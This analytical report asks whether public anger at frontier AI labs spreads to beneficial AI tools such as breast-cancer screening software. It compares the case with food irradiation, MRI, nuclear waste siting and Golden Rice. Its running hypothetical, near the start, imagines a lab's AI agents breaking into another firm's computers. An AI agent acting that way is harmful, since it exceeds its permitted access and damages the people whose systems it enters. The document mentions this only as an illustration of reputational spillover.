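# Does Distrust of Frontier AI Companies Spread to Beneficial Uses of AI?

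## What is reputational spillover, and why might it happen in AI?

Reputational spillover occurs when one organisation's conduct changes how people judge another organisation or product. For example, when a food company sells tainted goods, shoppers may also stop buying from its competitors. Marketing and risk researchers have studied such cases for about four decades. In artificial intelligence (AI), it is unclear whether public anger at a few companies reduces the use of tools that other people make, often for purposes that hardly anyone objects to.

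Frontier labs are the few companies that build the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Beneficial AI applications are AI tools whose main purpose is a public good, such as cancer screening, storm forecasting, finding software flaws or testing other AI systems.

Suppose a frontier lab's AI agents break into another firm's computers, and the story leads the news for a week. In the same month, a hospital is deciding whether to buy software that helps radiologists find breast cancer on X-rays. A small medical company wrote the software, trained it on breast scans and has never dealt with the lab. The break-in has no bearing on how well the software finds tumours, but the hospital's board may still hesitate to buy it, and some patients may ask that only a human read their scans. If they react this way because of the break-in, the lab's reputation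 has spilled over onto the software maker.

### The chain from anger to use

Several things have to happen before a scandal at a lab costs the hospital's software a single user:

1. People become angry at frontier labs.
2. Their opinion of "AI" in general falls.
3. They become less willing to use a particular tool.
4. They use that tool less.

Distrust may reach fewer people at each step from disliking AI in general to refusing a particular tool, so a large effect on attitudes can become a small effect on use. In a hypothetical example, a scandal turns 20 of every 100 people against AI in general. A quarter of those 20 become less willing to let software read their medical scans, and half of that quarter refuse it. The tool loses 2.5 users in every 100, which a hospital might not notice.

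Distrust can affect laws after step 2, without the remaining steps. A voter who never turns down a scan can still support a law that covers every AI tool, including screening software, so spillover into lawmaking could be large even where spillover into use is small.

There is already some sign that step 2 does not lead smoothly to step 3. In Ipsos's October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but they split almost evenly on whether it was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). It also matters who decides whether to use AI. Patients rarely pick their hospital's software and may not know it exists. The purchasing committee that does pick it may worry less about AI than about a lawsuit or a bad headline.

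### Three kinds of tool

What a loss of trust means depends on what the tool has to do with the labs.

An *unlinked tool* has no tie to a lab, and nobody presents it to its users as AI. Examples include a bank's fraud filter and an old program that sharpens X-ray images. If people turned away from these tools after a lab scandal, the cause would probably be broader than their feelings about AI.

A *name-only tool*, such as the hospital's screening software, shares little with the labs' products except the label "AI". These tools give the cleanest test of category contagion, which is negative spillover that reaches a whole category, such as "AI", and not only the offender's close competitors. Distrust of these tools can still be justified, for example if a scandal exposed a weakness common to all systems that learn from data, including the screening software.

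A *lab-built tool* runs on a lab's model. One example is an assistant that drafts doctors' notes by sending a recording of the appointment to a frontier lab's servers. Distrust of the lab may be reasonable here, since its security, data handling and decisions about the model all directly affect the patient. Someone who avoids the assistant after a security breach involving that lab is responding to relevant information.

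Vendors do not always disclose whose model they use, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a tool runs on a frontier company's model or only shares the "AI" label. A patient who is wary of both kinds of tool may be responding sensibly to that uncertainty.

### Why Americans are angry in 2026

The complaints are about jobs, data centres, security and, most recently, whether the labs' safety talk is sincere. In the October poll, ABC News reported, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, 73% saw a high risk that it will hack secure computer systems, and about two-thirds opposed building new data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. At local government meetings, 90% of public comments opposed new data centres, with water and power among the main worries, according to *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen,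 2026), though commenters are self-selected. AI companies also face lawsuits over loss of control, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. On 18 November, a coalition led by the non-profit published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The Center timed the statement to Anthropic's stock-market launch, as it explained in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), and more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

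Most of these figures measure feelings about AI rather than the labs, so steps 1 and 2 of the chain are hard to separate. People could be angry at the labs first and sour on AI as a result, or the other way round. The economist Paul Krugman thinks the feeling spread outwards. In *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (2026), he describes a movement that began with neighbours who did not want a data centre nearby and grew into doubt about the whole technology. He cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which only 28% of Americans wanted AI to move full speed ahead. The poll measured opinion in September but not how it had developed, so the spread remains Krugman's interpretation.

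### Coming to mind, and seeming to apply

Marketing researchers most often explain why a scandal spreads from one company to another with the accessibility-diagnosticity framework, which comes from psychology. In this framework, a scandal spreads only when the offender comes easily to mind as someone thinks about another organisation (*accessibility*) and the offence seems to reveal a problem with the whole category (*diagnosticity*). Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, applied the framework to brand scandals, with three experiments on when a scandal damages beliefs about a product category and about competing brands.

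The hospital patient hears about the break-in on Monday. On Thursday a nurse hands her a leaflet saying that an "AI-powered" system will help to read her scan. The label reminds her of the break-in, which makes the scandal accessible. She then judges, probably without noticing, whether the break-in is relevant to the system reading her scan. If she blames one careless company, her opinion of the scan won't change. If she concludes that AI systems do things their makers never intended, she will see the break-in as very relevant. A scandal about a data centre draining the local water supply would have come to mind just as readily, but it would have been hard to connect with a missed tumour.

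Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, apply the framework to systems that produce text and images. They name four similarities that raise accessibility: industry, type of organisation, country of origin and positioning (the image a company sells). Positioning is a problem for makers of beneficial tools because advertising a company as AI-driven helps its image somewhat in good times but makes it easier to associate with an offender in a crisis. Wang and Laufer also list five types of crisis that they expect people to treat as diagnostic of AI in general: faked or inauthentic content, job losses, technical failure, breaches of data security or privacy, and discrimination. The list covers the American grievances of 2026 about jobs and security, but not those about data centres.

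Wang and Laufer give another reason to expect spillover in AI. People see AI systems as more alike than human workers, so a fault in one system looks like a fault in all of them. Psychologists call this algorithmic transference, the tendency to generalise a failure from one algorithm to another more than from one person to another.

Wang and Laufer's case histories are weaker than their theory. *Sports Illustrated* published AI-generated articles under invented author names in 2023, and they write that suspicion spread to other publishers. Levi Strauss announced AI-generated fashion models the same year, and criticism spread to Target, Kohl's and Shein. In both cases they document critics and journalists widening their targets, but they don't measure readership, sales or trust at the other companies before and after, so they don't show that customers left.

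### Stigma

Stigma can work without even a hasty inference like the one the patient drew in the last example. The ancient Greeks used the word for a mark placed on a person to signify disgrace (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1999, *Coping with Stigma*). Social scientists have since extended it to places, products and technologies. In a 1995 article in American Scientist, Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Paul Slovic set out the idea of *technological stigma*, a lasting mark that leads people to avoid a technology, its products or the places linked with it more than its measured risk explains.

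Experience and news coverage attach feelings to images. When an image comes to mind again, the feeling comes with it, and if the feeling is bad, the person steers away before weighing any probabilities. Slovic and colleagues tested this mechanism while studying whether a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain would harm Las Vegas. According to an earlier draft of Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), participants wrote down whatever came to mind about several cities and then rated each image as good or bad. One participant's ratings added up to +10 for San Diego (beaches, a zoo) and −9 for Los Angeles (smog, drugs). These totals predicted where people said they would like to live, work and take holidays, and in one study, the holidays they actually took over the next 18 months. People whose images of Nevada included anything nuclear were much less keen to go there.

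That last result is the most similar to the hospital case, because a single association was linked to a lower opinion of a whole state. But this is a correlation, and people who dislike Nevada for other reasons may also be quicker to think of bomb tests.

Stigma can cause large financial losses quickly. In 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar, a chemical used on apples, could cause cancer. Millions of people stopped buying apples and apple products, and growers claimed losses of more than $100 million. Kunreuther and Slovic consider the evidence behind the report poor because it came from animals given enormous doses. But they also insist that some stigma is deserved and useful. A restaurant with a filthy kitchen ought to lose customers, and fear of the same loss leads other restaurants to keep their kitchens clean.

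People may not be able to tell at the time whether a stigma is justified or excessive. British beef consumption fell by 20% in late 1995 after press reports that eating beef might cause a fatal brain disease, and in 1999 Kunreuther and Slovic still could not say whether the reaction was wise or wildly exaggerated. The disease has since killed more than 170 people in Britain, and the shoppers now look better informed than they did then. Judging a fear excessive requires a good measure of the risk. Doctors can get one for a breast-screening program by counting missed cancers and false alarms, but there is no agreed measure for the conduct of frontier labs. That is one reason to keep distrust of the labs separate from distrust of the program.

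### How a small event becomes a large one

Neither account explains why one incident dominates the news for weeks while another of the same size disappears. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes this using an idea from communications engineering. An event sends out signals, and "stations" such as scientists, the news media, activist groups, public agencies and a person's own friends pick them up, strengthen or weaken them, and pass them on. People's responses then have further consequences, such as lost sales, new regulation and lower acceptance of other technologies. Kasperson and colleagues compare the spread to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, which reach the victims first, then the responsible company, then its industry, and sometimes other industries.

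How far a signal spreads depends partly on how much information there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols are attached to it. A large volume of information can raise alarm whatever its content, and Kasperson and colleagues doubt that reassurance can undo a frightening message, even when coverage is balanced.

They also stress an event's *signal value*, meaning what it seems to foretell. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause a great deal, because people take it as a sign that nobody is in control and that worse is coming. Their short list of events with high signal value includes officials resigning on grounds of conscience, which people take to mean that managers are hiding the risks, and scientists disputing a study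 in public, which people take to mean that the experts do not understand the hazard.

AI fits this description rather well because few people understand how the systems work and experts disagree publicly. For example, Nobel and Turing laureates signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* against a company that presents itself as the careful one. On the amplification account, a reader who remembers nothing else about the statement may still conclude that even specialists are worried.

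Kasperson and colleagues acknowledge a serious limit of their framework. Because it allows signals to fade as well as grow, it describes an episode after the fact but does not predict the next one. Their examples of fading signals are smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon gas in houses, all of which worried the public of the 1980s less than the evidence warranted. They called the framework fledgling and hoped a proper theory would follow.

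### Contagion or competition

A scandal can also help rivals through the *competition effect*, in which customers leave the offender for its competitors. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) describe a rival brand's manager as unsure, after a recall, whether buyers will think better or worse of the rival. They point to General Motors, which tried to win over Toyota owners by offering them incentives during a Toyota recall.

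The best-known evidence for contagion also concerns cars. The American Marketing Association's *Brands may suffer impact from rivals bad press* (2017) describes a study in which a 1% rise in public concern about one car model cost a rival model about $3.8 million a month in sales, an effect researchers called a "perverse halo". The damage was more likely when the two brands came from the same country. Apology advertisements could make it worse because they remind people of the crisis. Both findings are what we would expect from the accessibility account.

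Research on American consumers provides evidence for the competition effect. After a moral failure at a Japanese or German brand, these consumers became less inclined to buy other brands from the same country and more inclined to buy American ones. The same scandal therefore caused both contagion and competition, depending on whether consumers grouped a brand with the offender.

Even sellers can misjudge that line in advance. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, French makers of the same cheese at first celebrated. Then worldwide consumption fell by more than 25% for all producers, according to Kasperson and colleagues. The French makers had thought the problem was limited to Swiss cheese, but shoppers associated it with Vacherin in general.

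If distrust of frontier AI companies spreads to AI in general, a small company that makes AI software for hospitals suffers along with the labs. If it spreads only to giant technology companies, the small company might even gain customers who want to avoid the giants. Separating one member of a category from the rest, in people's minds or in law, is called *decoupling*. An industry whose firms can't do this has what management scholars call a reputation commons, a shared good name that any one firm can damage for the others.

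### Why a fall in use does not prove spillover

Suppose fewer patients accept the software after the scandal, as the hospital feared. The scandal may not be the cause. The invented figures below show the share of patients who agreed to have the software read their scans in two groups of towns. Local media covered the break-in heavily in one group and ignored it in the other.

| Towns | Before the scandal | After the scandal | Change |
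|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy coverage | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| No coverage | 58% | 50% | −8 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −2 points |

Acceptance of the tool fell by 10 points in towns where people heard about the scandal (first row), but it also fell by 8 points in towns where they did not. The second fall may have happened because a health insurer stopped paying for the software everywhere in the same month. Only the remaining 2 points could be spillover, and only if acceptance would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups of towns.

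The same arithmetic can hide a real spillover. If acceptance had risen from 60% to 64% in the towns with heavy coverage and from 58% to 68% in the others, the tool would have gained users everywhere, but the scandal would still have left acceptance in the heavily covered towns 6 points lower than it would otherwise have been. Because AI use is growing fast, a rising total does not rule out spillover, just as a falling total does not prove it. A scandal at a famous lab also reaches nearly everyone, so there are almost no towns without coverage to use for comparison. Researchers must find another comparison, such as similar software that nobody calls AI, or people who answered a survey just before the news broke.

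Even a good comparison leaves rival explanations to rule out, the simplest being that people dislike the tool itself. It may be inaccurate or slow, or they may not want a machine reading their scans, whoever made it. An experiment summarised in Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* found evidence of that last kind of dislike. Researchers gave 744 Americans news excerpts about advances in AI and 747 others excerpts about advances without AI on the same topics. People trusted the AI advances much less, even without a scandal to prompt it. The gap was widest for personal relationships and narrowest for medicine, where it came mostly from a lack of excitement rather than fear. But on the topic of language, the AI group read about ChatGPT while the other group read about how babies learn to talk. ChatGPT is a frontier lab's product, so some of the mistrust on that topic may have reflected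 feelings about OpenAI.

Another possibility is a general wariness of new or threatening things. The legal scholar Dan Kahan found, in a nationally representative survey of about 1,200 people, that those who worried about genetically modified food also tended to worry about carjackings and about children drowning in swimming pools. A person like that may resent the labs and refuse the scan without one attitude having caused the other. Because this wariness is fairly stable, it can explain why the two attitudes go together in a single survey, but it is much less able to explain a sudden change in the week of a scandal.

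Party politics can explain some of the hostility to AI, but clearly not all of it. President Trump promotes AI and has called warnings about it a hoax, and Krugman suspects that some of Trump's opponents reject the technology because he likes it. In the October poll, 63% of Democrats called AI bad for society, against 47% of Republicans, according to ABC News. But that is still nearly half of the president's own party, and majorities in every partisan group saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. A researcher could estimate the effect of party by checking whether refusals of the hospital's software rise after a lab scandal among Republicans as well as Democrats, or whether they rise and fall with elections and other political events instead.

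## Did fear of nuclear power spread to food irradiation and medical scanning?

Nuclear power is an older example of an unpopular technology that could have harmed related, useful ones. Food irradiation (which kills germs in food), nuclear medicine and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) have all shared the words "nuclear" or "radiation" with reactors and bombs. Food irradiation and nuclear medicine also have a physical link to reactors, which produce some of the radioactive material they need. Both use ionising radiation, which has enough energy to knock electrons off atoms and damage living cells. MRI uses magnets and radio waves, so it shared only a word with reactors. That makes it the closest match to a tool that shares only a name with frontier AI, such as the hospital's breast-screening software.

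### Irradiated food

Processors irradiate food by exposing it to gamma rays, X-rays or an electron beam. The radiation kills insects and bacteria such as *Salmonella*, slows ripening and stops vegetables from sprouting. It does not make the food radioactive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has evaluated the process for more than 30 years and considers it safe. The FDA notes that the World Health Organization, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the US Department of Agriculture agree. The World Health Organization's review covered 500 studies, according to *Food Irradiation* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

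Irradiating half of America's meat and poultry would prevent about 853,000 infections, 7,300 hospital stays and 185 deaths a year, according to an estimate cited in *Focus Groups Exploring U.S. Adults' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Related to Irradiation* (Ablan, Low and colleagues, 2023). Yet companies sold only 15 to 18 million pounds of irradiated ground beef and poultry in the United States in 2011, according to UC ANR, the University of California's agricultural extension service. That is less than 0.1% of the meat and poultry Americans eat.

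Spices did much better. American processors irradiated about 95 million pounds of spices and seasonings in 1999, by GAO's count. By 2010 the figure was about 175 million pounds, or a third of all commercial spices, according to an industry estimate in Food Safety News (2010). Packaged irradiated meat must carry a label and a special symbol, while irradiated pepper inside a salami needs neither. In the European Union, where even irradiated ingredients must be labelled, processors treated almost 4,200 tons of food in 2022 and 2023 together (Whitworth, 2025, *Use of food irradiation in Europe drops again*). In 2010, American processors treated roughly 40 times as much per year in spices alone. Labelling can't explain the whole gap, because European law also allows irradiation of fewer foods.

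Irradiated fruit sells despite its label. The American Nuclear Society's *Food Irradiation* put American consumption of irradiated food at about 15,000 metric tons in 2010 and growing rapidly. Much of this was tropical fruit such as mangoes and papayas, which exporters treat to meet American rules against insect pests. Shoppers who want an Indian mango usually can't buy an untreated one.

### The pork auctions

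Fox, Hayes and Shogren's *Consumer Preferences for Food Irradiation* (2002) tested how descriptions of irradiation change what people will pay. They recruited 87 adults from households in Ames, Iowa, gave each an ordinary pork sandwich, and let them bid to swap it for one irradiated against *Trichinella*, a parasite. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so nobody gained by bidding less than the swap was worth to them.

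Everyone bid five times after reading a basic description of irradiation and the parasite. One group then read a favourable description from the American Council on Science and Health, which stressed official approval and lives saved. Another read an unfavourable one from a consumer advocacy group, Food and Water, which suggested that irradiation might cause cancer and that cooking works just as well. A third read both. Everyone then bid five more times.

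Rousu and Shogren (2006), in *Valuing Conflicting Public Information About a New Technology*, later worked out who would have bought the irradiated sandwich in a shop if it had cost 30 cents more than an ordinary $2 one.

| Description read | People | Would buy before reading | Would buy after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable only | 18 | 7 | 10 |
| Unfavourable only | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 50 | 19 | 9 |

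Among those who read both descriptions, ten people abandoned the irradiated sandwich and nobody switched to it. The unfavourable text had more influence, although it came from an advocacy group and Fox and colleagues considered it unscientific. But Rousu and Shogren estimated the dollar value of that influence and found it was 68% lower per person when people also read the favourable text.

The groups that read only one description were tiny, and all the bidders lived in one university town. The experiment also does not isolate fear of anything nuclear. Only 10 of the 87 bidders disliked food irradiation at the start, and people who worried about food safety were more likely to go back to the ordinary sandwich, even though the irradiated one was meant to be safer. Rousu and Shogren suggest that people choose the risk they know. A frightening description of another unfamiliar process might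 have had the same effect.

### Was the problem only cost?

A sceptic could say that irradiated meat failed simply because it costs more and few people want it. Irradiation adds up to 25 cents a pound to the price of meat and poultry, according to Food Safety News' *For food safety's sake, zap it with irradiation* (2025). For beef at $5 a pound, that is up to 5% more for a benefit the buyer can't see.

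Ablan and colleagues found some support for this view. In 2021 they held online discussions with 56 American adults and asked them to choose between pictures of irradiated and ordinary ground beef at different prices. Participants almost always picked the cheaper package, irradiated or not. Some thought cooking would kill any germs. But a few refused the irradiated beef even at a 20% discount, and all the participants had just heard a favourable description with no opposing one. The pork auctions suggest that irradiated food does best in that situation.

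Weak demand also can't easily explain why irradiated meat is so rare. In Ames, 31 of 87 people would have paid the 30-cent premium before they read either side's leaflet. Real shoppers are less attentive than people in an experiment, but even if only one in fifty behaved this way, shops would sell far more irradiated meat than they do. Most people in the 2021 discussions did not know what irradiation was, so they can hardly have been rejecting it. More likely, meat companies and supermarkets don't offer the product because they expect a bad reaction. Ablan and colleagues note that consumer acceptance is often cited as a barrier. If so, stigma may have kept irradiated meat out of shops through the decisions of a few cautious companies, much as a hospital's purchasing committee could turn down the screening software before any patient objected.

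### Why MRI lost the word "nuclear"

An MRI scanner puts the patient inside a strong magnet and sends radio waves into the body. Hydrogen nuclei absorb the waves and send back signals, which a computer turns into an image. Physicists called the effect nuclear magnetic resonance, after the atomic nucleus, and the medical technique was first called "NMR imaging".

Hospitals and radiologists then dropped "nuclear" from "nuclear magnetic resonance" (NMR). According to *MR vs MRI vs NMR*, the word had largely disappeared from the names of the imaging methods by the mid-1980s, at least partly because patients worried about nuclear energy and radioactivity. Radiopaedia, a reference site for radiologists, gives the same reason. *MRIs and the Perception of Risk* dates the change to the late 1970s, but the later date is more plausible because hospitals installed their first commercial scanners in the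 early 1980s. Chemists, who don't work with patients, still call the technique NMR.

MRI use has grown greatly since the renaming, which the abstract of *MRIs and the Perception of Risk* calls the most important safety decision about the scanners. But the renaming may not have caused the growth. No group of hospitals kept the old name for comparison, and MRI shows soft tissue in great detail without X-rays, which would have attracted doctors under any name. The renaming is good evidence that doctors expected stigma to spread, but weak evidence that it would have spread if the name had stayed the same.

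### Why patients accept nuclear medicine

Nuclear medicine has kept the word "nuclear" in its name, and it puts radioactive material into the patient. Doctors inject a small amount of a radioactive substance and take images of where it collects, for example in a tumour, or use a larger dose to destroy diseased thyroid tissue. They do tens of millions of these procedures worldwide each year.

The best explanation for why patients accept medical scans is that the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit, on a doctor's advice. In the late 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The members ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while a panel of experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. The members were therefore not afraid of radiation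 as such, since they were less worried than the experts about its medical use. But X-rays are familiar and have a harmless-sounding name, so the ranking might not hold for an injection of radioactive sugar. Cancer patients may also dislike the injection and accept it anyway, in which case heavy use is weak evidence of their attitudes.

### The forecast for Las Vegas

Researchers tried to forecast the stigma that a nuclear waste site might create. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, about 90 miles from Las Vegas, as the only site to study for permanent storage of highly radioactive waste. Nevada's government paid for research into the possible economic damage, including the city-image experiments described earlier.

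In an early national survey, the share of people who said that a nuclear waste store 100 miles away would make a place less attractive ranged from 41% for a convention to 73% for raising a family. Slovic, Layman and colleagues (1991), in *Perceived Risk, Stigma, and Potential Economic Impacts*, doubted that people could predict their own behaviour years ahead, so they measured the images people associated with places instead. In 1988 they ran two telephone surveys in Phoenix and one of executives who choose business sites, with about 400 people in each. When they added up each person's ratings of their own images, the totals identified that person's favourite holiday city 55% of the time, against 25% by chance. People might have rated their images to match their preferences, so the researchers repeated the test in Oregon with strangers doing the rating, and the method identified the favourite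 city 66% of the time.

The forecast also depended on people coming to associate Las Vegas with the waste store, and the evidence for that was weak. People associated a nuclear waste store with danger, death and pollution. But only 2 of the more than 1,500 images they gave for Las Vegas were nuclear, although the government had been testing nuclear weapons in the same part of Nevada since 1951. About 10% of people gave nuclear images for Nevada, and 49% of them ranked it last of four states for a holiday, compared with 27% of the rest. Slovic and colleagues replied that the tests were secret and underground, whereas tens of thousands of waste shipments would be in plain view. They considered large losses a credible possibility but declined to estimate their size.

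The losses have not happened, but the federal government abandoned the waste store around 2010 and has put no waste there. O'Connor (2001), in *Are Fear and Stigmatization Likely, and How Do They Matter*, a review for an Energy Department contractor, argued that careful investors and retirees would already have been avoiding southern Nevada if the plan frightened them, and found the opposite. The county around Las Vegas grew from about 1.4 million people in 2000 to 2.3 million in 2020. This is good evidence that a plan alone does not stigmatise a city, but it does not show what effect an operating store would have had, especially after an accident.

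O'Connor also describes two studies that help explain the gap between images and behaviour. Hank Jenkins-Smith found that people with the most negative nuclear images of Nevada also tended to dislike gambling, so those most likely to avoid Las Vegas because of the waste were not going anyway. He and Kishore Gawande examined 9,432 property sales in South Carolina around the time of well-publicised shipments of spent nuclear fuel. In the urban county, homes on the route lost nearly 3% of their value relative to homes five miles away. They found no loss in two counties that were more rural.

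An actual accident can cause much more damage. In 1987 two men in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open a cancer-therapy machine from an abandoned clinic. The radioactive caesium inside contaminated several hundred people and killed four. People shunned the city, even though the radiation came from medical equipment. Slovic and colleagues report that hotels elsewhere turned away people from Goiânia, hotel occupancy in the region fell by 60% for six weeks, and prices of goods made there fell by 40% for over a month, although nobody ever found contamination in them.

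### After Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power plant, and three reactor cores melted. Governments thousands of miles away changed course, even in places with no tsunami risk. Germany, which had extended the lives of its reactors only months before, closed eight of its 17 almost at once and the last three in 2023. In June 2011, 94% of Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power. Switzerland decided to build no new reactors, and 58% of its voters backed the ban in 2017. Japan had shut down all 54 of its reactors by May 2012. Britain and France kept their programmes, while China paused approvals for new plants and then resumed them.

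Much of this has since reversed. Japan has restarted more than a dozen reactors, and in 2023 an Asahi Shimbun poll found that a majority favoured restarts for the first time since the accident. The Swiss government proposed lifting its ban in 2025, but Germany has not reopened its plants.

In the United States, support for nuclear energy fell from a record 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016 and was back at 61% in March 2025, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Gallup (2026) found that 46% of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 32% in 2019 and the highest share yet. Cheap natural gas probably contributed to the decline, and worries about energy probably contributed to the recovery. Bisconti Research (2026), which specialises in polling on nuclear energy, found that people who saw energy as a more serious problem were more favourable to nuclear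 power.

People are still warier of a reactor nearby, with 53% opposed and 45% in favour. AI data centres are now even less welcome. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose a local data centre and 48% strongly oppose one, compared with 34% who strongly oppose a local nuclear plant.

### Where the stigma spread and where it stopped

The nuclear label seems to have hurt products when people saw it while choosing and could easily choose something else. Shoppers saw the label on irradiated ground beef and could buy an unlabelled package from the same shelf. Irradiated spices avoided this problem because shoppers saw no label, and tropical fruit did because there was no untreated version to buy. Nuclear medicine kept the label, but its patients had a strong reason to accept it and a doctor recommending it. By this pattern, patients could either accept or refuse the breast-screening software.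 The leaflet mentions AI and a patient can ask for a human reader, but she also has a doctor's advice and a personal stake in an accurate result.

How long stigma lasts seems to depend on whether people keep encountering the product. Goiânia's hotels and factories recovered within weeks, and American support for nuclear power took about 14 years to return to its earlier level. Food irradiation has not recovered alongside nuclear power. European processors irradiated 46% less food in 2022 and 2023 than in 2018 and 2019, while opinion of nuclear power was improving in much of the world. Belgium accounts for about 70% of the European total, so a few customers there could have caused much of the drop. But shoppers also cannot change their minds about irradiated meat if shops do not sell it.

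## Did opposition to Monsanto hold back crops made for the public good?

Unlike food irradiation, genetically modified (GM) crops were linked to a well-known and widely disliked company, Monsanto. The American company sold a weedkiller along with seeds for crops that could survive it. It had also made Agent Orange for the US military, and it sued farmers who saved its seed. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 and dropped the name.

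Genetic modification changes an organism's DNA, often by inserting a gene from another species. It can give crops traits that ordinary breeding can't easily supply, such as resistance to an insect. Universities, governments and charities have used it to develop crops meant to help malnourished children and small farmers. If anger at Monsanto held those crops back, they are the closest precedent for a frontier AI lab's conduct making people distrust a cancer-screening tool.

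### Golden Rice

White rice contains almost no vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind each year because they lack the vitamin, and that half of them die within a year. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, and Peter Beyer, of the University of Freiburg, described a rice whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The Rockefeller Foundation and public bodies in Europe paid for the early work, and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation later supported its development.

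Companies held patents on many of the methods, so the inventors gave the commercial rights to Zeneca, which soon became part of the seed company Syngenta. In return, public breeders could use the technology free, and farmers earning under $10,000 a year could grow the rice and save its seed without paying a fee. Monsanto also granted free licences. Golden Rice was therefore linked to the industry, but nobody stood to make much money from poor farmers growing it.

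The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, led the work on Golden Rice in the Philippines with the non-profit International Rice Research Institute. They applied for field trials and food use in February 2017, according to the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024). Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, protested within six weeks. Regulators allowed a field trial in 2019 and commercial planting in July 2021. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States also cleared the rice, according to *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops.

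In October 2022 MASIPAG, Greenpeace and 12 other petitioners went to the Supreme Court, which sent the case to the Court of Appeals. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the order was still in force and the appeal undecided, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

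### Breeders, regulators and activists

Supporters of the rice often blame activists for the delay. In 2013 protesters uprooted a trial plot in the Philippines, and in 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter asking Greenpeace to end its campaign. After the 2024 ruling, the country's science academy, NAST PHL, complained in *766 more national scientists, academicians and top scientists signed* (2024) that the court "unnecessarily delays its overdue innovations".

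Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study how farmers adopt new crops, disagreed in a 2017 article in *Agriculture and Human Values*. They argued that Golden Rice was late because breeders had not yet produced a variety farmers would want to grow, and that the ruin of one plot could not explain so many years of delay. The timeline up to 2017 mostly supports them.

| Years | What happened |
|---|---|
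| 2000–2005 | The first rice contained little beta-carotene. Syngenta's scientists then made a version with up to 23 times as much. |
| 2005–2017 | Breeders crossed the trait into Asian varieties. The first line they chose yielded poorly, so they switched to another. |
| 2017–2021 | Philippine regulators reviewed the new line while opponents lobbied against it. |
| 2021–2024 | Filipino farmers began planting on a small scale. |
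| 2024 onwards | The court order stopped planting. |

Seventeen years passed between the first publication and the applications that led to the 2021 permit. The yield problem was real, as Indian breeders working with an early line found that the inserted DNA had disrupted a rice gene involved in growth and stunted the plants. But Stone and Glover wrote before the court case, and breeding problems can't explain why farmers had to stop growing a rice that regulators had already approved.

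Potrykus argued in *Nature* in 2010 that the rice had been ready in the laboratory by 1999 and that rules singling out genetic engineering had held it up. That overstates how ready it was, because the 1999 version contained little beta-carotene. The science writer Ed Regis made a better case for blaming regulation more than Greenpeace in his 2019 book *Golden Rice*. Regulators assess each insertion of DNA separately, so developers have to choose one early and pay for its safety tests, and a bad choice is slow to undo. Regulation therefore contributed to the breeding delay.

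The regulation is harder to trace back to Monsanto. The European Union and the Philippines adopted their first rules on modified organisms in 1990, six years before Monsanto sold its first GM seed. Distrust of the company did not start the regulation, though it may have made later rules stricter.

### What opponents said about the public crops

Some opponents treated public crops as company products. The University of the Philippines Los Baños owns and licenses Bt eggplant, which the court stopped in the same ruling as Golden Rice. Yet PAN Asia Pacific's *Court Victory Vs. Golden Rice And Bt Eggplant In The Philippines 'inspiring'* contrasts "profit-driven" technologies with the farming methods the campaign group prefers.

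Another example is a rice with extra iron and zinc, which PhilRice and the International Rice Research Institute developed to reduce anaemia and stunting in children. They intend it to supply 30% to 50% of the estimated iron and zinc needs of preschool children and of pregnant or breastfeeding women. A MASIPAG officer warned that such crops would replace traditional seeds with corporate-owned ones, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026).

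But these groups also had objections that would apply to any developer. In 2017 the government's anti-poverty commission collected complaints about Golden Rice from civil society groups, and the Court of Appeals listed them: too little consultation, too little openness, no independent risk assessment and no comparative studies. MASIPAG also argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which no seed will fix. Someone who believes that would oppose the rice even if Monsanto had never existed. Campaigners may also mention corporations because doing so persuades people, even if corporations are not their own main reason for opposing the rice.

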